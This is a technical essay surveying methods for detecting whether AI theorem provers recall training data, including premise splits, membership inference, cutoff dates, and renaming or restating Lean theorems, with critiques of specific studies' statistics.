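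The filter gives good evidence about exact overlap but weaker evidence about memorisation, because it misses documents that state a problem in other words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* goes too far in arguing that a model trained on the filtered data cannot have memorised the test items. Liu and colleagues found in their deletion experiments that models can complete many passages after the exact text has been removed from the training data.

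One could train two Lean provers that differ only in whether their training data includes the 16 miniF2F problems, and compare their scores on those problems. The other 228 problems would show how much scores vary between training runs for unrelated reasons. Each of the 16 problems is worth more than six percentage points, so the experiment would need several runs. It could still miss recall if other copies remain in the data, or exaggerate recall because removing a whole document may also remove useful lemmas.

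### Splitting a library by its premises

A developer who controls the training data can also set theorems aside before training, as Yang and colleagues did with their random split and their stricter split by unseen premises. The stricter split keeps similar theorems together. For example, both quaternion lemmas use the same premises, so one cannot be in the training set while the other is in the test set.

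The scores of four methods show how hard the gap between the two splits is to interpret:

| Method | Random split | Unseen premises | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReProver | 51.2% | 26.3% | 24.9 |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4 | 29.0% | 7.4% | 21.6 |
| `tidy` (no training) | 23.8% | 5.3% | 18.5 |

The drop in `tidy`'s score reflects only the harder theorems. GPT-4 is also a useful comparison because Yang and colleagues did not train it on either version of the data. It may have seen many of the proofs on GitHub, but that applies to both test sets. Subtracting `tidy`'s drop from ReProver's leaves 6.4 points that memorisation might explain, and subtracting GPT-4's leaves 3.3. Yet ReProver kept about half of its original score while the other two kept only about a quarter, so in relative terms ReProver looks less affected. ReProver's 24.9-point drop therefore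 does not measure memorisation.

The split doesn't force a prover to use the new premise, either. ReProver without retrieval was trained on no proofs that used those premises, yet it proved 23.2% of the theorems, perhaps by finding other proofs or guessing the names of lemmas. The guarantee also applies only to data that the developers control. A prover built on a model already trained on Mathlib may be able to recall the test proofs, however they are later split.

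### Asking the model to finish the text

Without access to the training data, a tester can give the model the beginning of a theorem and see whether it produces the rest word for word. Yang and colleagues print a miniF2F problem that looks like this in current Lean:

```
theorem mathd_numbertheory_293 (n : ℕ) (h₀ : n ≤ 9)
    (h₁ : 11 ∣ 20 * 100 + 10 * n + 7) : n = 5
```

The second hypothesis means that 11 divides 2007 + 10n. If the tester cuts the text off just after `11 ∣`, a model that continues with `20 * 100 + 10 * n + 7` has almost certainly seen the problem, because nothing before the cut determines those numbers. If the tester cuts it off after `n =` instead, the right answer is no evidence that the model has seen the problem, because it can work out that n is 5. The proof would also be a poor test, since `omega` proves the theorem in one step and most provers would try it anyway.

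A model that can complete a problem's statement has memorised the problem, but not necessarily a solution. Testing for a memorised solution requires a fairly long proof with some arbitrary choices, such as an unusual name for an intermediate fact or an unnecessary detour. Even then, the model may have learned the text from a near-duplicate.

A model's failure to complete a proof from its opening is only weak evidence that it did not recall the proof from its training data. The model may need a longer opening to reproduce the proof, or later training may have taught it to answer questions rather than continue documents. It may also have memorised the argument in English and written it in Lean without copying an existing Lean proof.

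### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest method uses the model's average loss on the text, which is low when the model finds each token easy to predict:

```
loss(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)
```

Here x is a text of n tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. A tester chooses a threshold and classifies every text with a lower loss as part of the training data.

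Some texts have a low loss even if the model never trained on them. For example, the proof `by omega` is easy to predict after a simple arithmetic goal. One remedy is to subtract the loss of a second model that did not train on the text, so that only unusually good predictions count as evidence of recall. But if the second model is worse at Lean, almost any proof will appear to come from the first model's training data. Comparing the model's loss on a theorem with its loss on a renamed or restated version avoids the need for a second model.

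False negatives are common because a given proof may appear only once or twice among the trillions of tokens used to train a large model, which can leave the model's loss on it almost unchanged. A proof may also have an ordinary loss in Lean if the training data contained it only in English.

Errors matter especially when few of the tested texts were in the training data. Suppose a model has seen 16 of the 244 miniF2F test problems, and a method detects half of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It will flag about eight problems correctly and eleven incorrectly. A tester who knew the error rates could use these results to estimate how common contamination is, but not to conclude that the model had seen a particular problem.

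It is also easy to overestimate the accuracy of such a method. Measuring it requires texts known to be in the training data and texts known not to be, and the obvious choice for the second group is recent texts. In Lean, old and new texts may differ in syntax, lemma names and even language version. A method that only detects Lean 3 would then appear to detect training data accurately.

### Using theorems from after the cutoff

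A model cannot have trained on a proof that nobody had written by its cutoff, so outsiders can test for recall by comparing the prover's success on theorems from before and after that date. Newer theorems may be harder, but an older model can serve as a control if its cutoff precedes both groups. Suppose a new prover solves 60% of the theorems from before its cutoff and 45% of those from after it, while the older one solves 40% and 32%. The new prover's score falls by 15 points and the older one's by 8, which leaves 7 points that exposure to the proofs in training might explain. Part of that difference could still come from changes in Mathlib, for instance if the new prover relies on outdated lemma names.

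Hu and colleagues built miniCTX around dates. It contains 762 theorems from six sources, and they distinguish three levels of novelty:

- At the theorem level, the proof is absent from the training data.
- At the context level, the code that precedes the theorem is absent as well.
- At the project level, the whole repository is absent.

The 100 theorems from Mathlib were all added since March 2024, but a model may know the rest of the file well, so they test generalisation at the theorem level. A formalisation of the prime number theorem that began in January 2024 can test generalisation at the project level for any model with an earlier training cutoff. The set also includes exercises from a Lean version of *How to Prove It*, a textbook first published in 1994. Models could have seen those exercises in English, regardless of when the Lean code was written.

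A proof kept out of the training data can still appear in the prompt. GPT-4o proved 11.7% of the miniCTX test theorems from their statements alone and 27.1% when it also received the preceding part of the file. In one of the files, a theorem about rectangles has the same proof as the theorem just before it, `simp [Rectangle, uIcc_comm]`. In an experiment on a single file, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the earlier definitions and lemma statements, and its score rose from 22.4% to 34.1% when they added the lemmas' proofs. Some of these successes may therefore be close copies of proofs in the prompt rather than in the training data.

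A date split also stops working for newer models. Theorems from spring 2024 were new to models trained in 2023, but a model trained in 2026 has probably seen them. Hu and colleagues planned regular updates for this reason.

*RLMEval* (Poiroux, Bosselut and Kunčak, 2025) tested five models on 613 of the main theorems from six research projects in Lean. One model, Llemma 7B, came out before the first commit to any of the projects, so it cannot have learned from their code. The other four are more recent, and too little is known about their training data to rule this out. The best of these four, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, proved 8.8% of the theorems with 128 tries at each, when it could use the projects' main theorems but not their minor lemmas. It had scored 75.6% on miniF2F with only 32 tries at each problem.

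Poiroux and colleagues point out that contamination would inflate such models' scores, and the scores are low even so. This is a fair defence of their main conclusion, that these provers were still weak at research mathematics, but it doesn't show where the successes came from. The models did best on the project about Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 3, where DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B reached 32.1%, and worst on the one about Carleson's theorem in analysis, where no model scored above 2.73%. Proofs of Fermat's theorem for exponent 3 have been in print for more than two centuries, so even Llemma's training data may include one in English. But the Lean proofs in that project are also much shorter, averaging 8.8 lines against 27.0 for Carleson, which may be enough to explain the difference in scores.

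When judging whether a model recalled a proof, it sometimes matters more when the answer was published than when the problem was. In *Large Lemma Miners*, Peled, Kroening and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find the auxiliary lemmas needed to verify 109 properties of hardware designs. Many of the designs had been public for years, but the researchers knew of no published lemmas for them, so they argue that memorisation is unlikely. They were less confident about examples adapted from C programs, for which similar lemmas may exist online. They did not test for recall directly. When the models could revise their answers, together they solved all 31 of the C examples that had not been used to write the prompts, and 82% of 60 properties of other designs. Recall may have contributed to this difference, but the C examples are also short, and some are variants of examples in the prompts.

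### Comparing AI proofs with Euclid's

Euclid's *Elements* is an extreme case of exposure, because its proofs have been in print for centuries. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three models to prove all 465 propositions in ordinary prose. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite, but no human proof. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. The researchers then compared the results each proof cited with those cited in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

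Jaccard similarity is the share of cited results that two proofs have in common (1 minus the Jaccard distance). The three Opus runs had an average similarity of 0.68 with one another but only 0.37 with Heath. The lower figure doesn't show that the model was not reciting Euclid, because Opus cited nearly twice as many results as Heath, about 3,575 per run against 1,889. Even if Opus had cited everything that Heath does, along with its extra citations, the similarity would have been only about 0.53. Many of the extra citations were to definitions and axioms, which Heath often leaves implicit, so a model that remembered Euclid's argument perfectly and spelled out every step would also get a low score.

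An AI judge therefore also compared the arguments, and human experts did some checks. About 73% of the Opus proofs used the same argument as Heath's, usually at a different level of detail, and the rest used a different one. Fable used Heath's argument for 431 of the 465 propositions, and GPT-6 Astra did for 304.

This agreement is compatible with recall but does not establish it. The models were given the earlier propositions, which Euclid arranged to help prove the later ones. Simple propositions may also leave little choice of method. The share of Opus proofs that took a different route rose from 10% for propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. This could be because short proofs are easier to remember, or just because they are easier to rediscover. The similarity between the Opus runs doesn't show which, since one model may produce similar proofs whether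 it remembers them or works them out.

Li and colleagues studied style and did not set out to test recall. One could test for it by writing new propositions in Euclid's system, matched to the old ones for difficulty, and having people prove them only after the models had finished. If the models' proofs agreed with those human proofs much less often than with Heath's, recall would be a likely reason.

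## Renaming and restating theorems to test for recall

Writing new theorems takes a lot of expert time. A cheaper test starts from a theorem that the model may have seen, changes the wording while keeping the mathematics, and compares the model's success on the two versions:

```
drop = Pr[success on the original] − Pr[success on the changed version]
```

If a model relied on a stored proof, renaming or restating the theorem should make that proof harder to retrieve or copy. Researchers can rarely compare a model that trained on the proof with one that did not, so they compare the same model's results on the original and changed versions. This substitute works only if the two versions are equally hard for a prover that has seen neither, and most problems with these tests come from the difficulty of meeting that condition.

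### Four kinds of change

Researchers change theorems in four main ways. Here is how each would apply to `sum_even`, the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even.

| Change | Applied to `sum_even` | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Call the numbers `x` and `y`, and give `Even` a made-up name | The names no longer suggest which lemmas to use |
| Equivalent rewriting | State the conclusion as `2 ∣ a + b` | A different lemma or tactic may suit the goal |
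| New definitions | Define the natural numbers and their addition from scratch | Mathlib's lemmas about natural numbers no longer apply |
| Combination | Take four even numbers and prove that a + b and c + d are both even | There is more to prove |

Any of these side effects could lower the score of a prover that had never seen the original.

### Renaming the Natural Number Game

Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, renamed everything in the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial. Players build arithmetic from Peano's axioms using only basic tactics such as `rw` and `induction`. The game suits a renaming test because it does not depend on Mathlib and all the definitions and earlier theorems fit in the prompt, so a model never has to guess a new name.

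Li took 68 theorems from the game and scrambled their names at six noise levels. At level λ, a program replaces each character with probability λ^2.5 and also inserts and deletes a few characters. Level 0 is the original game, level 0.2 replaces about 2% of the characters, and level 1 leaves nothing of the old names. Five models attempted every theorem five times at each level. Li then tested whether accuracy and response time differed between the levels by more than chance would explain.

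| Model | p-value for accuracy | p-value for response time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0242 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0863 | 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.1573 | below 0.0001 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 0.3077 | below 0.0001 |

All five models were significantly slower with scrambled names. Accuracy fell significantly for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o but not for the other three, which reason at length before answering. Li concludes that the two models that lost accuracy rely on matching familiar patterns.

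The p-values are too weak to support the first half of that conclusion. For GPT-5, p = 0.086 means that if scrambling the names had no effect, differences at least as large as those observed would occur in about one experiment in twelve. This is weak evidence that accuracy changes, not evidence that it stays the same. With five runs per level, the experiment could miss a real drop of a few points. Showing that accuracy is stable would require deciding how large a drop would matter, say 5 points, and then showing that the confidence interval for the drop lies within that margin. Showing that GPT-5 copes better than GPT-4o would require comparing their drops directly, because p-values of 0.09 and 0.02 are not far apart.

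The statistical test also ignores the order of the noise levels. Li noticed that partly scrambled names sometimes lowered accuracy more than fully scrambled ones, perhaps because the remaining fragments were misleading. If lost recall were the only cause, accuracy should fall steadily as the names become less recognisable.

A more basic problem is that the renamed theory is still Peano arithmetic. Here are the two rules that define addition, first with their usual names and then with invented ones:

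```
a + 0 = a                     pq a k = a
a + succ b = succ (a + b)     pq a (wz b) = wz (pq a b)
```

Anyone who has studied Peano's axioms could recognise `pq` as addition and `wz` as "the next number". Li acknowledges this limitation and reports that no model translated the names back or mentioned Peano in its answers. This is weak evidence against recall, because a model can use a familiar pattern without naming it.

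### A grader that asks for hidden names

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) studies renaming more thoroughly in a neighbouring field, the writing of formal specifications. It uses TLA+, a language in which engineers describe how a system behaves over time. A model reads an English description of a system, such as a group of processes that wait for each other at a barrier, and writes a formal specification. A program called TLC then explores every state that a small version of the system can reach and checks the required properties. The researchers took 111 published specifications, replaced every name the original engineers had chosen with a random string of the same length, and updated the descriptions to match. The renamed specifications still passed TLC's checks.

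Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a correct specification in 28.3% of attempts with the original names and 18.2% with the new ones, a drop of 10.1 points (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 15.7). GPT-5 fell from 9.2% to 7.0%. People who use renaming to test for contamination would normally read the drop for Opus as a sign of memorisation.

Most of the drop came from the grading. In 78 of the 111 tasks, the grader checked for at least one name that wasn't in the description. For the barrier task, it checked for `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty`. A model might guess `TypeOK`, a conventional name in TLA+. After renaming, the grader checked for `Octvcq` and `Bvwcdylhaazalut` instead, which no model could guess or remember. On these 78 tasks, Opus's score fell from 11.3% to exactly zero. On the other 33, it fell from 68.5% to 61.2%, and the confidence interval for that drop, from −2.4 to 18.2 points, includes zero.

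Bisharat and colleagues therefore wrote a second grader that ignores names and checks whether the model's specification allows the same behaviour as the reference. It could handle 90 of the tasks. They confirmed that it accepted all 90 renamed references and rejected 105 specifications that they had deliberately altered. Under this grader, the drop for Opus shrank from 10.4 points to 3.1, with an interval from −0.9 to 7.3. GPT-5 scored 10.9% with both sets of names. The 90% interval for its change, from −2.9 to 2.9 points, lies within the study's 5-point margin. This is better evidence of stability than a non-significant p-value, although the margin is nearly half of GPT-5's score.

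Two other controls tested whether the original drop came from the random names themselves or from memorised files. In the first, Opus proposed meaningful replacement names, which worked for 77 tasks. Under the original grading, it scored 20.0% on those tasks with the meaningful names and 19.7% with random ones. This doesn't show that meaningless names are harmless, because both kinds of renaming also replaced the hidden names. With the second grader, the comparison was inconclusive.

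In the other control, Opus saw the first 40% of each published file and had to continue it. It reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of the real file for 46 of the 111 specifications. But it did the same for 25 of the renamed copies, which had never been online, because TLA+ files share so much boilerplate. Renaming lowered Opus's score by 8.7 points on the 46 tasks whose files it could continue and by 11.1 points on the other 65. If memorised files had caused the drop, one would expect it to be larger on the 46.

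Hidden names are less of a problem in Lean tests, because the prover normally receives the exact statement it has to prove. The problem could still occur if an experimenter renamed the lemmas in a library without showing the prover their new names.

### Separating memory from the cost of new names

A drop that survives better grading could still have two causes. The model may have remembered the original, or the new names may simply be harder to work with. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows what Opus and GPT-5 trained on, so Bisharat and colleagues turned to models that they could train further themselves. They split the 111 tasks into two halves and fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 4 31B, each on one half together with 292 other tasks. This made every test task familiar to one copy and new to the other. These are Gemma's success rates under the grader that ignores names:

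| | Original names | New names | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on the task | 22.0% | 17.1% | 4.9 |
| Copy not trained on it | 14.0% | 12.7% | 1.3 |
| Advantage from training, in points | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Renaming cost the trained copy 4.9 points. It also cost the other copy 1.3 points, although that copy had no fine-tuning on those tasks to remember. The difference of 3.6 points is an estimate of how much renaming interfered with memory:

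```
loss from memory = (original − renamed) for the copy trained on the task
                 − (original − renamed) for the copy not trained on it
```

The estimate is uncertain because there were only 90 tasks, and its interval runs from −0.9 to 8.2. An earlier run with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, gave a similar estimate of 3.3 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 7.3. For Qwen, however, renaming lowered the untrained copy's score by 4.9 points. Without the untrained copy as a control, someone might have attributed Qwen's entire drop to memory. The researchers say memory plays no part in the drop on untrained tasks, which is a little too strong, because both models' earlier training data may have included the public files.

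The bottom row of the table shows that training on a task still gave Gemma a 4.4-point advantage after every name had changed. Qwen's advantage was 7.6 points with the original names and 4.2 with the new ones, and the interval for the second figure, 1.1 to 7.8, excludes zero. Renaming therefore removed only about half the benefit of having seen the task.

The same pattern is clearer in the probabilities that the models assigned to the reference specifications, since these do not depend on the model producing a correct answer. For Qwen, training raised the average log-probability per token by 0.34 with the original names and 0.18 with the new ones. Qwen must have memorised more than the names, because renaming reduced the gain even on unchanged text such as keywords.

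The researchers trained these models on each specification and the same description used in the test. Ordinary contamination is more likely to involve only the file. When they trained another pair of Qwen copies on the files alone, the advantage with the original names was only 2.7 points, and the interval included zero.

Random names also take more tokens to write. The renamed specifications averaged 1,630 tokens and the originals 1,457, so the fine-tuned models reached their output limit slightly more often. This doesn't explain why Qwen did worse after renaming, since it still lost 9.8 points on the 43 tasks where no output was cut off. But longer names may explain some of the slower responses in the Natural Number Game, where Li measured only the time between sending a query and receiving the answer.

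### Equivalent statements of the same theorem

Rewriting a statement keeps its familiar vocabulary but changes its form. Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, produced 5,726 rewritten versions of the 488 miniF2F problems. One problem is to prove that the set S of positive whole numbers x with x² + 4x + 4 < 20 has two members. A rewritten version replaces the inequality with (x + 2)² < 20 and the conclusion `S.card = 2` with `2 = S.card`.

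Two theorems can each be proved from the other without being equivalent, as with n + 0 = n and 3 + 0 = 3, so the researchers compared hypotheses and conclusions instead. In Lean, they proved that the original hypotheses imply each hypothesis of the new version and that the new conclusion implies the original one, then did the same in the other direction. They also removed versions that needlessly complicated a problem, for example by writing 1 as 0!, or that did some of the work for the prover.

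They call a prover *success invariant* if its chance of success is the same for all equivalent statements. None of the provers they tested came close. The table compares eight attempts at the original statement with eight attempts at one rewritten version chosen at random.

| Prover | Validation half: original | Rewritten | Test half: original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% |
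| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6% | 53.9% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |

All three models did worse on the rewritten versions, and they lost more on the validation half than on the test half. Developers use the validation half to choose between versions of a model and sometimes train on it. Olejniczak and colleagues infer that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depends on forms of statement that influenced its development. The comparison resembles the one between the two copies of Gemma, with the test half as the unfamiliar material. But the problems were not split according to what the models had seen, and the models may have seen the test half too. The larger loss on the validation half also disappears when DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes out its reasoning before the proof. With eight attempts, it then lost 2.2 points on the validation half and 2.5 on the test half.

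Success rates on individual problems can change much more than these averages, and in either direction. For several problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at the original statement but succeeded in 8 or even all 16 attempts at a rewritten one. Losing a remembered proof can't explain these improvements, so wording evidently affects provers for reasons other than recall of the original.

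The theorem names may have made the rewritten problems easier to recognise. The researchers instructed GPT-5.4, which wrote the new versions, to keep each theorem's name and add a suffix, as in `mathd_algebra_405_v2`. Unless they removed these names before testing, a model could identify a problem from its name, however different the formula looked. A prover that works one tactic at a time and reads only the proof state would not see the name, because Lean does not normally display it there.

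For *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) asked mathematicians to restate 30 university-level problems so that they looked quite different. One original problem was to prove that the weighted averages of three given points form a certain triangle. The restated version was to prove that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the three points. Most of the models they tested solved the originals substantially more often than the restated versions.

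This could be a sign of recall, but the restatement also requires the prover to connect convex sets with weighted averages, a step that the original does not need. The numbers are also small. Goedel-Prover-V2 scored highest of the fourteen systems in the main comparison, solving 21.88% of the whole benchmark, and at that rate it would solve only six or seven of the 30 originals. Only the problems that a model solves in one form but not the other provide evidence of a difference. If there were five such problems, at least four would favour the original 19% of the time even if neither form were easier for the model.

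### Why it helps to spread attempts over several wordings

If success depends on the wording and nobody knows which wording is best, it makes sense to try several. Suppose a prover has N attempts and divides them equally between K wordings, and let sᵢ be the chance that one attempt at wording i succeeds. If attempts are independent, then

```
Pr[at least one success] = 1 − (1 − s₁)^(N/K) × … × (1 − s_K)^(N/K)
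```

For example, suppose a prover always fails on half of a theorem's wordings and has a 20% chance of success per attempt on the others. If it makes eight attempts at one random wording, its chance of proving the theorem is 42%, which is half of the 83% chance it has on a workable wording. Its chance rises to 50% with four attempts at each of two random wordings, and to 57% with one attempt at each of eight. The average chance per attempt is 10% in every case. Concentrating the attempts does worse because a bad wording wastes all of them, while a good one often yields several proofs when only one is needed.

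Olejniczak and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Let X = 1 − s be the chance that one attempt at a random wording fails, and let a = N/K be the number of attempts per wording. If the wordings are independent draws, the chance that all N attempts fail is

```
(E[X^a])^K = ( (E[X^a])^(1/a) )^N
```

The expression inside the outer brackets on the right is a power mean, a type of average that increases with a unless X is always the same. Fewer attempts per wording therefore lower the chance of total failure.

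The proof assumes that no wording is better than another in advance. Real provers do better on the original wording, so the theorem does not guarantee that spreading attempts will beat spending them all on the original. With 64 attempts per problem on the test half of miniF2F, the results were mixed:

| Prover | Original only | One random rewriting | Eight random rewritings | Original and seven selected rewritings |
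|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 66.8% | 64.8% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 59.0% | 56.4% | 59.9% | 57.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.8% | 55.2% | 57.4% | 57.6% |

Eight wordings did better than a single random one for every prover, as the theorem predicts, but not always better than the original. The budget covers only proof attempts and excludes the GPT-5.4 calls used to produce the selected rewritings, which cost about $0.009 per problem.

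The improvement could involve recall. The researchers selected the seven rewritings by the prover's average loss on the statement, preferring lower losses. Membership inference uses the same quantity to guess whether a text was in the training data. A statement with a low loss may be in a style that the prover handles well, or it may be close to a statement that appeared in the training data with its proof.

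### Tao's definitions in place of Mathlib's

*TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the definitions themselves. The benchmark consists of 150 exercises from the Lean version of *Analysis I*, Terence Tao's textbook, which builds many basic objects from scratch, starting with the natural numbers. Each exercise comes with the definitions needed to state it, and is paired with a version that states the same mathematics using Mathlib's definitions. GPT-5.1 wrote the Mathlib versions with the help of web searches and Lean's error messages, and human reviewers corrected 33 of them. Some of Tao's definitions differ slightly from Mathlib's, so the reviewers accepted a pair if both versions had essentially the same purpose and proof strategy.

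| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Mathlib's definitions | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.3% | 72.7% | 23.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.3% | 70.7% | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.3% | 69.3% | 28.0 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.0% | 50.0% | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3% | 70.0% | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0% | 60.7% | 14.7 |
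| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0% | 64.7% | 12.7 |

The specialised provers lost about 26 points on average (including DeepSeek-Prover-V2 without its written reasoning). The general-purpose models GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro lost about half as much. GPT-5.1 did better on Tao's versions with eight attempts than any specialised prover did with 128.

The difference between the two versions grows with the number of unfamiliar definitions. For the 35 exercises that need no special definitions, the provers averaged 67.1% on Tao's version and 68.1% on Mathlib's. For the 34 that need ten or more, they averaged 6.4% on Tao's version and 53.4% on Mathlib's. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the unfamiliar definitions, not the difficulty of the tasks.

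The two versions involve the same mathematics, but Tao's takes more work to prove. One exercise, a form of backwards induction, says that if a property passes from each number m + 1 down to m, and holds for n, then it holds for every number up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. In the Mathlib version, the prover can use many existing lemmas and automatic procedures for natural numbers. In Tao's version, it must work with a new type of number and first prove simple facts about addition and order. Tao's version would therefore be harder even for a prover with no memory of either. The close agreement on exercises without special definitions doesn't rule out the extra work as an explanation, because Mathlib's lemmas remain available for those exercises.

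A fairer comparison would supply proved versions of the missing lemmas for Tao's numbers and show their names to the prover. If the difference then disappeared, the missing lemmas would explain it. A remaining difference would make it more plausible that provers depend on the particular definitions they trained on, but it would not show that they recall individual proofs, because a prover may have learned how to work with Mathlib's numbers in general.

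Taylor and colleagues also removed the definitions from the prompts. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B still solved 30.0% of Tao's versions, and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 20.0%, only two points fewer than before. A manual review found that most of the solved exercises needed either no special definitions or ones close to Mathlib's, so the provers may have guessed any missing definitions rather than recalled them from Tao's public files.

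### Inequalities built from easier ones

In *Ineq-Comp*, Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether provers that can prove two simple statements can also prove their combination. They started with 75 fairly easy olympiad-style inequalities, each with a proof in Lean, and made two variants of each. For a² + b² ≥ 2ab, with a and b non-negative, the first variant multiplies the inequality by a copy in new variables, giving (a² + b²)(c² + d²) ≥ (2ab)(2cd). (If the smaller side might be negative, they add the two inequalities instead.) The second variant makes a substitution, such as a² for a and b² for b, giving a⁴ + b⁴ ≥ 2a²b².

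These results cover the 25 problems that use the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, so each problem is worth 4 percentage points. Each prover had 3,200 attempts per problem.

| Prover | Original | Two copies combined | Variables substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 96% | 84% | 76% |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 80% | 44% | 64% |
| STP | 64% | 44% | 40% |
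| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 60% | 4% | 24% |

Goedel-Prover-SFT went from 15 solved problems to one. The provers had even more trouble when the researchers combined two inequalities. With 128 attempts each, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 22 of 100 such problems, and the other whole-proof provers solved fewer than eight. All these provers date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

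Reliance on a single tactic could explain the drop more simply than memorisation of the originals. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the provers rely heavily on `nlinarith`, which tries to derive an inequality by combining known facts, such as that squares are never negative. The variants have twice as many variables and higher powers, so the tactic has far more combinations to search. A prover that always calls `nlinarith` could therefore solve many originals and few variants without remembering any of the problems. Running `nlinarith` on its own, with a fixed set of hints, would show how much of the drop this explains, just as running the fixed tactic `tidy` did for the two ways of splitting Mathlib.

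Combining problems also adds work. If a prover has a 50% chance of proving an inequality and has to find a separate proof for each copy, its chance of proving both in one attempt is 25%. The single-attempt success rate of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, averaged over the problems it could solve, fell from 50% on the originals to 25% on the variants. The match may be a coincidence, since the two averages cover different problems and half of the variants involve no copying. A good mathematician would also notice that one proof works for both copies.

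Zhao and colleagues also put the Lean proof of the original inequality in the prompt. This should help a great deal if a prover fails on a variant only because it can no longer retrieve that proof. They report that performance remained poor for all models, but one model improved greatly on one kind of problem. With 128 attempts and written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B went from 32.6% to 84.0% on combined copies of inequalities based on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Its score on combined copies of the mean inequalities in the table above fell only slightly, from 19.2% to 16.0%.

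In a further experiment, they generated thousands of new variants of the 25 mean inequalities, with proofs, and trained Goedel-Prover-SFT on them. The model's score on combined copies of those inequalities rose from 4% to 56%, but it improved little on substitutions or on variants of the other 50 inequalities. Training can therefore raise a model's score on variants of familiar problems without teaching it a method it can use elsewhere.

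### The argument from a drop in score

The usual argument for recall has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The prover succeeds less often on the changed version than on the original.
2. A prover that had seen neither version would find them equally hard.
3. Therefore, having seen the original helped the prover to prove it.

The second premise fails if the grader looks for hidden names, if Mathlib's lemmas no longer apply, or if there is more to prove. Unfamiliar notation can also undermine it, in a subtler way. A prover trained on thousands of theorems about `Even` may do worse when the predicate has a strange name, even if it was not trained on the theorem being tested. Its training helped it with the familiar name, but this is not recall, because the training data contained no proof of the theorem or of a close variant.

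One can separate these explanations by making the same change to theorems that the prover cannot have seen. Unfamiliar notation should lower the score on seen and unseen theorems by about the same amount, whereas lost recall can only affect the seen ones. A larger drop on the seen theorems is then evidence of recall, as in the experiment with the two copies of Gemma. If the prover's training data is unknown, the unseen theorems could be ones added to Mathlib after the prover's training cutoff. They should match the older theorems in difficulty and proof length, since a change of notation may lower the score more on theorems with longer proofs.

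### The argument from a stable score

If a prover's score stays the same after renaming, it is just as risky to conclude that the prover did not rely on recall, because many remembered proofs still work with new names. The four tactics that prove `sum_even` need only new variable names, and `omega` needs no change. The experiments with Gemma and Qwen suggest that memory of a task can remain useful even when every name is different.

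A large number of attempts can also hide a drop. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B lost 7.3 points on the rewritten validation problems with eight attempts, but only 4.2 with 64. Developers can also train for stability directly. Olejniczak and colleagues compare their method with EvolProver, whose developers added transformed statements to its training data. On the inequalities of Zhao and colleagues, with 32 attempts, EvolProver scored 65% as high on the variants as on the originals, compared with 30% for Goedel-Prover-DPO. A prover trained this way may have learned to ignore irrelevant differences in general, or memorised more versions of the same problems.

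A tester can also check whether a prover is recalling the original by doing the reverse of renaming, which is to change the mathematics and leave the wording almost the same. The miniF2F problem `mathd_numbertheory_293` asks which digit n makes 2000 + 10n + 7 divisible by 11, and the answer is 5. If the final 7 becomes a 4, the answer is 2. The Lean statement normally includes the answer, so the tester would leave it blank for the model to fill in. A model that still answers 5 is probably recalling the old problem. For a theorem with a longer proof, the tester could choose new numbers for which the old proof fails but an equally short one exists. A prover that reproduces the old proof would do much worse on the altered theorem than on a renamed copy of the original, while one that works the proof out should do about equally well on both.

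Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, used small edits of this kind to test how faithfully seven models translate informal proofs into Lean. The edits changed a number or symbol, or deleted the justification for a step. One example derives 2x = 14 from 2x + 3 = 17, and an edit might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation would keep the mistake, but the models often restored the original content. This is not necessarily recall, because a model can work out from 2x + 3 = 17 that the number should be 14 without having seen the problem.

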